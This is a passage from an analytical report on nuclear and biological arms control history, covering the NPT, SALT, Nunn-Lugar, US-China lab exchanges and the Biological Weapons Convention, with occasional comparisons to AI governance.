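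Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They are probably right, because neither leader wanted an agreement enough to accept the other's terms. This counts against the hypothesis that framing drives cooperation. Baruch appealed to the survival of humanity when he told the delegates, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), but his terms still put his own country first.

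### After the Cuban crisis

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the United States could no longer expect to fight a nuclear war without losing cities. That October it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, spent thirteen days trying to avoid a war, while their messages took hours to send, translate and deliver. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance of the settlement on the radio.

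In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. Each had a selfish reason to want it, since a slow or garbled message could get its own people killed. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship and not to join the fighting. Soviet forces could watch what the aircraft did next, so Moscow didn't have to rely on his word alone.

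The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried for years to ban all tests, but they disagreed about inspections. From a distance, Western experts couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted about seven visits a year to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered two or three, because he suspected the inspectors would be spies. The treaty avoided the need for visits by leaving out underground tests, since each side could detect the other kinds of tests from outside the country.

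The treaty served both governments' interests. It reduced the radioactive fallout landing on their own people and made it harder for other countries to develop a bomb, while both could keep improving their own weapons through underground tests. France and China, which had the most to lose, refused to sign.

Language may have helped in this case. Kennedy had won the presidency in 1960 after warning of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. In June 1963 he gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and Soviet newspapers printed it. Within weeks, Khrushchev accepted a test ban that left out underground tests. It is reasonable to give the speech some credit, but the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both men eight months before it, and leaving out underground tests removed the part of the ban the negotiators couldn't agree on.

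### Limiting everyone else

The two superpowers then worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964, and Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Moscow was particularly afraid of a West German bomb. Washington did not want an ally to start a nuclear war that Americans would have to join. In August 1967, while American forces were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, the two governments submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty.

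The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force two years later. It is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, promised to pursue disarmament but set no date for it. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

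The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each country tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself, then leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. Inspections work much better at declared sites than at secret ones. In the 1980s inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept a stronger agreement that gives it access to more places.

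The IAEA has much less power than Baruch's authority would have had. It doesn't own the world's uranium, and its strongest response to cheating is to report a country to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these inspections. This exemption made it easy for the superpowers to sign, but it also led to other countries' main complaint, that the treaty treats them unequally. India refused to join for this reason and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers in May 2026 that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promise if the five did not keep theirs.

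Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although American and Soviet protection of their allies also helped to keep the number down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports an argument that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. This explains the contrast with 1946 quite well, when Baruch asked the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, to accept the American lead. The NPT left the two rivals equal and restricted other countries, so neither superpower had to put humanity's interests ahead of its own.

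### What inspectors reveal

Limiting their own missiles was harder, because each superpower had to check on the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race often leaves both poorer and no safer. They argue that a government won't limit its weapons unless it can see whether its rival is cheating, but whatever shows the rival's compliance may also show where its forces are and how to destroy them. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating but not enough to help an attacker, which is impossible for many weapons.

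The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* calls this a trade-off between transparency and security. Both countries had faced it in 1946, when the Soviet Union had targets to hide and the United States had a tiny arsenal.

President Eisenhower faced the same problem in 1955, when he proposed that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Five years later, American satellites started taking the photographs without permission, and the Soviet Union soon had its own.

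Satellites eased the conflict between transparency and security in two ways. Missile silos, submarines under construction and large radars are easy to see from space, so each side could count them without sending inspectors. The satellites also took pictures whether or not there was an agreement, so signing one exposed little that a rival couldn't already see.

The agreements of May 1972 depended on each side's ability to monitor the other's missiles by satellite. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the superpowers agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them.

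Each country had reason to promise not to defend itself against missiles. If either had built a good defence, the other would have built more missiles to overwhelm it, and both would have spent money to make the balance more dangerous. A country with a strong defence might also have been tempted to strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left. While both sides remained exposed to retaliation, a surprise attack would have been suicidal for either.

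Washington and Moscow also had separate reasons to sign. The Soviet Union had been adding launchers quickly while the United States had not, so the freeze restrained Soviet growth with little effect on American plans. The US Senate had approved funds for missile defence in 1969 only after a tied vote, and President Nixon could not be sure that the funding would continue. Moscow got recognition as an equal and a limit on a technology in which it feared American superiority. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements usually serve several purposes, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once. Governments can therefore agree on a limit even when they want it for entirely different reasons.

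The 1972 SALT limits covered launchers, which satellites could see, but not warheads. Both sides responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, so warhead numbers kept rising. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges that SALT failed to reduce arsenals but credits it with preparing the way for later treaties that did.

Nixon had to change his idea of winning before he could sign an agreement on equal limits, which would have ruled out the clear American military superiority he had campaigned on restoring in 1968. Soon after taking office, he said that "sufficiency" was a better term. The new word helped him defend an agreement at home, but he adopted it after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, so the rivalry itself probably prompted the change in language.

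Counting warheads required people on the ground. Soviet leaders accepted this only in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and was much less afraid of openness than Stalin had been. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles and let each country's inspectors into the other's bases. Under later treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

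Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, so harsh language evidently didn't rule out a later treaty. His language had softened by then, but he had also been dealing for two years with Gorbachev, who was offering inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

### How the limits came apart

Most of these limits have now gone. The three main treaties ended in different ways:

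| Treaty | What it limited | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 to build more defences |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing a banned Russian missile |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 on each side | It expired in February 2026 with no replacement |

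The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the clearest case of a government giving up a working limit because it wanted more freedom. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. He did not cite Russian cheating as a reason to withdraw. The threat he named was real, though Washington could have tried harder to amend the treaty. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

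The INF Treaty ended mainly because Russia violated it. The Obama administration, which strongly supported arms control, publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile and spent years trying to bring it back into compliance. Trump then withdrew the United States from the treaty. Another reason for leaving was that China, which had never been a party, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty barred the United States from having.

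The war in Ukraine ended New START's inspections. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after its 2022 invasion, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine*. The numerical limits lasted until February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to them while the two sides negotiated, but Trump refused, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China (Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026)).

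Shortly after New START lapsed, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In September the Kremlin was still complaining that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

China's build-up gives Washington a serious reason to want a different treaty, because the United States may have to deter two large nuclear powers at once, but a much weaker reason to refuse to keep the old limits a little longer. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) puts China's arsenal at an estimated 620 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and reports that Beijing stays out of talks because of that difference. China was not going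 to close an eightfold gap in a year. A better argument for refusing was that Russia had stopped inspections, so the United States could still count Russian launchers by satellite but could not check how many warheads each missile carried.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that the United States, Russia and China have no shared idea of stability on which to build an agreement, because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and the other two want to overturn it. But the Soviet Union also wanted to overturn that order, and it still signed the treaties of 1972. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Trachtenberg has a stronger case for doubting that rivals will keep their promises, given the collapse of the INF Treaty.

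Nationalist politics probably explains more of the collapse of arms control than China does, provided that Russian nationalism counts as well. The United States ended the ABM Treaty and the last New START limits because it preferred freedom of action. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the inspections, and its deployment of a banned missile was the main reason the INF Treaty ended. After about 2010, China made each American decision easier to defend, but it had little to do with the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and did not force the United States to let the New START limits end in 2026.

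The NPT has lasted better because most of its members still benefit from it, but their agreement about it is weakening. In May 2026 its five-yearly review conference ended without a joint document. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

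The five nuclear powers accused one another of building up arsenals and avoiding talks, yet Flatoff and Kimball report that they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both this resistance and the Iran war for the lack of progress. The rivals' shared interest in restricting others made the NPT possible in 1968 and now leads them to resist the disarmament half of the bargain.

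The final draft also dropped the first version's line about keeping human control over nuclear weapons, although Biden and Xi had affirmed that principle in Lima eighteen months earlier. The UN's account does not identify who wanted the line removed.

In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, said the same in 2022 and added the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He also notes that the five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

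Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, which satellites could largely check. He also wants them to promise not to load more warheads onto their existing missiles. Satellites can't see that, so the five would have to let inspectors in or trust each other.

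## When have nuclear rivals shared safety technology?

A government can sometimes make a rival's nuclear weapons safer without inspecting them. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, told a public conference in Michigan that the United States was putting coded locks on some of its nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the locks and install its own, because a missile fired by a Soviet officer without permission would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders.

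In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and interviews to study why American nuclear safety help reached some rivals and not others. The United States helped the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and Russia after the Soviet collapse, but it withheld its weapon locks from China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century.

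Ding argues that sharing depends partly on how complex the safety technology is. A government can pass on a simple one as general information, for example in a speech. A complex one requires close technical contact and a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing secrets, according to the summary of his finding in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

Hostility alone doesn't explain the pattern. Relations with Moscow in 1962 were far worse than relations with Beijing in the mid-1990s, and Pakistan was an American partner. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the other differences between them, including domestic politics and Russia's economic collapse.

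### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The crew can't arm the weapon until their superiors authorise its use and give them the code. The first American versions were fairly simple electromechanical switches. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for weapons stationed in Europe, where sometimes only a few American guards controlled an allied crew's access to a nuclear bomb.

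McNaughton explained the purpose of the locks without explaining how to build them. Soviet engineers could design a lock themselves once they had the idea, so the speech could be useful without revealing much. A lock also doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, though it may make a government more willing to send weapons out to its forces, so even this technology isn't purely protective. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American example contributed.

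China asked for help with the same technology twenty years later. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

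The legal objection was weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By the 1990s the United States had a better reason for caution, because its locks had become part of the weapon's design and explaining them would have revealed some of that design. In 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with locks. If they were right, the American refusal protected some secrets but did not keep the technology from China.

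The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 on helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, but had decided that the law prevented it from sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons, a fear that doesn't arise when a country designs its own lock after hearing the idea described in a speech.

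RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent for protecting oneself by making a rival safer, but warns that technical help with AI safety could also advance the rival's capabilities.

### Securing Russia's arsenal

The Soviet Union's collapse created a nuclear danger for the United States. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus all had nuclear weapons on their territory, and Russia also had huge stocks of uranium and plutonium but little money to guard them. In 1991 Congress authorised a programme to help. It was officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, but became known as Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

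Treaties already required many of the cuts that the programme paid for, but the former Soviet states could not easily afford to carry them out. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon agency in charge, gives the totals up to May 2013:

| Item | Total around 1994 | Eliminated or deactivated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
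| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. The warhead figure is less impressive than it looks, because "deactivated" warheads were not necessarily dismantled.

The US Energy Department ran a related programme to protect Russia's nuclear material from theft. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a review by Congress's auditors, puts American spending at more than $1 billion over two decades. The work covered 25 sites by 2010. American and Russian specialists put up fences, sealed containers and built databases that recorded how much material was in each building. American agencies had also improved security at 62 Russian warhead sites by 2007, GAO reported at the time.

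Most of this equipment could have been used to guard any valuable store, and it didn't improve Russian warheads. But it freed up money that Moscow could spend on other things, including weapons. Russia also limited what the Americans could see, and kept them out of major facilities in three closed cities that produced material for weapons. Trust grew out of joint scientific work that began in 1992, when Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories.

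Lugar described the programme in terms of national interest. He says in *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* that it showed the threat of such weapons could produce "extraordinary outcomes based on mutual interest". The cooperation survived the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008.

US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security largely ended after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine. The main agreement had expired in June 2013, but work on nuclear material continued under a narrower one until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all of it in response to American sanctions. Congress then largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new work in Russia. The two governments stopped cooperating because of a real conflict, as the rivalry hypothesis predicts, and there is little evidence that rhetoric alone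 would have ended the programme.

The Americans left some work unfinished, and at one site they never learned whether Russia had installed several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors. GAO found that the sites had generally become better at maintaining their own security, but that US officials knew little about conditions after 2014. Outside experts thought Russia was probably still guarding against intruders but not adequately against theft by staff. Uranium stolen by an insider could be used against either country, so both lost something when the visits stopped.

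### The exchanges with China

Chinese weapons scientists began looking for American contacts soon after the two countries established full diplomatic relations in 1979. Their main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who arranged Agnew's visit and later brought senior weapons designers to Los Alamos.

Both countries used these contacts to learn about each other. Agnew took rock samples home from China's test site for Los Alamos to analyse. In June 1990 China let five Americans tour the site and other weapons facilities, although it knew that only two of them were Los Alamos weapons scientists. The other three were connected with American intelligence analysis. Four years later, the US Energy Department refused China's request for a return visit to the Nevada test site.

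Hecker wanted a programme with China like the one he was building with Russia. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents an accidental explosion from setting off a nuclear one. In October 1994 he visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. Its scientists talked openly about many subjects, but they didn't tell him that their organisation was conducting a nuclear test that week.

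The State Department approved exchanges but limited them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material. Six American agencies supervised the scientists. The largest result was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed how to guard and account for nuclear material. They held it at a civilian institute, and by then, Hecker says, Los Alamos had lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists.

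The exchanges with China lacked much of what had sustained the work in Russia. Nobody thought Chinese nuclear material was in the same immediate danger of theft. The Mianyang laboratory also wanted something Washington was not willing to offer. In 2004 its former head, Hu Side, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material and related tasks, and that the laboratory was much more interested in basic science. Cooperation on basic science would have been harder to separate from weapons work, because the laboratory needed that science to maintain warheads after China stopped nuclear testing in 1996.

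The Chinese exchanges also had weaker political support than Nunn-Lugar. Two prominent senators from different parties backed Nunn-Lugar, while the exchanges depended heavily on Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official who left in 1997.

### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee later widened its inquiry to include nuclear secrets, and took testimony about them on two days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, all nine members, including four Democrats, approved the report in December. They concluded that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, and that the theft gave it design information "on a par with our own".

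In April 1999, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* confirmed that China had obtained classified information by spying and said this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. American intelligence could not determine how much China had obtained, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, voted for the report but called the "on a par" claim "a reach."

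Newspapers had already made the story much bigger. In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory soon dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to keep him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations serious but says nobody has proved the allegations of Chinese spying at the laboratory.

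American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and Beijing then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. Admiral David Jeremiah and five other independent experts had warned in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that the value of such contacts "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets". They mentioned safety and the control of weapons among the subjects worth discussing.

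### Bad framing or a justified response?

Congress was right to investigate the loss of warhead designs. It also had some reason to examine the exchanges, because American intelligence listed contact with foreign scientists among the sources of China's technical progress. Hecker thinks that China was much less interested in particular secrets than in learning how Americans built and ran their laboratories, and that it later rebuilt its weapons complex along American lines. He is arguing that China did not succeed simply by stealing, but his account also strengthens the case for examining the exchanges, because it shows that innocent visits could help a rival's weapons programme.

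None of this required Washington to give up joint work with China on guarding nuclear material. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the Cox Report did not try to weigh what the United States had gained from the exchanges against what it might have lost. Panofsky was not neutral, since he had spent years building ties with Chinese physicists, but his objection is sound, because demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material gives China very little help in developing warheads.

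Espionage doesn't always end cooperation, either. Soviet spies stole the design of the first American plutonium bomb, yet Washington later told Moscow about the locks on its nuclear weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme continued after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years, in 1994. Ames sold the names of American agents rather than warhead designs, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the danger of unsecured Russian nuclear material and the senators' defence of the programme mattered a great deal to its survival.

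The attempt to restart the laboratory exchanges is better evidence that framing had its own effect. By late 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell was calling relations with China the best since Nixon's first visit. Hu and Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons laboratories, both wanted to resume work. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, first asked for an official letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get other officials to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and Hecker blames the impression left by the Cox Report.

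Qian had a personal reason to insist. Hu told Hecker that the report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, because many Chinese people believed its claim that the scientists owed their success to stolen designs. An American argument about security had therefore made cooperation harder for the Chinese officials who most wanted it. Qian also let a dispute over wording block work that would have made China safer.

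This is some of the strongest historical support for the framing hypothesis, because relations had improved and the people who would do the work were willing to cooperate. But Hecker took part in these events and favours cooperation, and much of his evidence comes from private conversations. Some American officials may also have sincerely believed that China had gained more than the United States, and so refused to sign a statement they thought was false.

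Cooperation continued in less sensitive areas, as the selective hypothesis predicts. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories worked with Chinese civilian agencies to improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker believes China's weapons facilities benefited indirectly, although Americans could no longer visit them to check. Russian weapons laboratories kept working with their Chinese counterparts on science relevant to weapons, so ending the American exchanges did not isolate China's programme.

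Official cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear security has since broken down as well. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, blames strategic competition. In July 2026 it brought experts from both countries together for unofficial talks at the training centre their governments had opened ten years earlier.

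## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspections?

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The United States had worked on these weapons since 1943 and had a factory in Arkansas for making them in bulk. Tests over the Pacific had convinced its scientists that a cloud of germs could infect people across a very large area. The weapons probably worked, but Nixon's officials had no clear plan for using them.

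That October, staff of the National Security Council wrote that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review in the spring. He also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped two separate programmes together, according to a summary of one of his staff meetings in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The change of label probably made it easier to give up biological weapons without giving up chemical weapons, which the armed forces wanted to keep.

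Declassified papers and the recollections of people involved give two main reasons for the decision. First, biological weapons added little to nuclear deterrence. They were a poor way to retaliate because germs take days to make people ill and their effect depends on the weather, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Second, American research would show other countries how to make a cheap weapon, and one that could never afford a hydrogen bomb might manage to grow anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed this second argument on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

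In public, Nixon justified the decision by saying that humanity already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The private arguments were mostly about American security, and they were enough to persuade the government to give up its biological weapons unilaterally. The decision was also unusually easy because the United States kept its nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned it in his memoirs.

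Nixon also kept defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger told the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological weapons programmes.

### A ban on purposes

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted any treaty to ban chemical weapons too, but dropped that condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. They also promise to cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Nearly every country has joined.

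Article I of the Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, without listing specific agents. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Under it, a hospital may keep a supply of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, because doctors use tiny doses to treat muscle spasms, but an army may not stockpile it as a weapon.

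Because this test is based on purpose, it covers a virus that AI designed last month as fully as it covers smallpox, and diplomats don't have to update a list. But an inspector can't measure purpose. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine may use the same strain and equipment as one that grows it to fill a bomb. Jervis's security dilemma is especially severe when defensive and offensive work can look alike.

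The negotiators left out inspections because Moscow would not accept inspectors on its territory and Western governments didn't insist. Nixon had given up American biological weapons unilaterally on the reasoning that they were nearly useless to a country with nuclear weapons. The same reasoning made Soviet cheating seem like little threat to the West, so inspections looked less necessary than they were. An early British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision. Under the final treaty, a government that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

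### The programme Moscow kept

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but worked for the armed forces. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce go as high as about 60,000. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill. Planners wanted one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

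Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had closed its programme but had no agreed way to prove it. Inspections might have removed this excuse for the Soviet programme, but Soviet leaders were so committed to the weapons that they would probably have found another reason to continue.

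In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but could not prove its suspicions, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and was now Russia's president, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues then went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that meat from a market would not have produced.

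Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from defectors, mainly Alibek and Vladimir Pasechnik. Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the Convention came into force.

### What could inspectors have found?

Some evidence comes from January 1991, when Moscow let American and British specialists visit four Biopreparat sites. Staff had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still found far more production capacity than vaccine research seemed to need, and chambers for testing how germs spread after an explosion. They didn't believe their hosts' claim that the work was defensive, but they had already read Pasechnik's account and knew what to look for.

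In 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, including military ones. The agreement collapsed within a few years. Russia has never admitted foreign inspectors to its main military biological laboratories.

UN inspectors had much greater powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq said that a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed, and for several years inspectors could not disprove this by visiting the plant. Paperwork was more useful. It showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not convincingly explain where much of this material went. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents at the plant.

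Iraq gave inspectors that sort of access only because it had lost a war. With the same access in the Soviet Union, inspectors would have had a good chance of exposing the Soviet programme, which needed huge fermenters and lines for filling bombs. They would probably have missed a small team in an ordinary laboratory, which can destroy its cultures in hours and regrow them from a single vial. So inspections could have made it much harder to build a large arsenal in secret, but they could never have shown that a country had no programme at all.

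### Ten years of work on a protocol

The Soviet revelations made governments take checking compliance more seriously. In 1991 the Convention's parties asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, from satellite images to sampling inside laboratories, and concluded in 1993 that none was sufficient alone but some combinations would be useful. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995.

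By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong. It could also have investigated a suspected weapons site or an unusual outbreak if enough governments on its executive council agreed. Under this system, inspectors could have gone to Sverdlovsk within days or weeks, with the council's support.

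On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes to the text would fix it. That December John Bolton, a senior State Department official, tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. The review conference adjourned for a year, and the parties never resumed the negotiations.

### The American case, and the replies

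The United States argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. A government with a secret laboratory would leave it off its declaration, and visitors to declared sites would find only legitimate work, so a clean report might give false confidence. Supporters replied that they had never promised certainty. They argued that intelligence agencies could compare the declarations with their own information, and that a cheating government would have to hide more and lie more often.

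The second American worry was that visits would reveal secrets about biodefence, such as which diseases American troops had no protection against. The third was commercial, because a drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which a visitor could carry out on a swab. Supporters proposed to address both problems with managed access, in which the host covers equipment, limits sampling and decides which rooms visitors may enter. They also pointed out that chemical companies already accepted international inspections.

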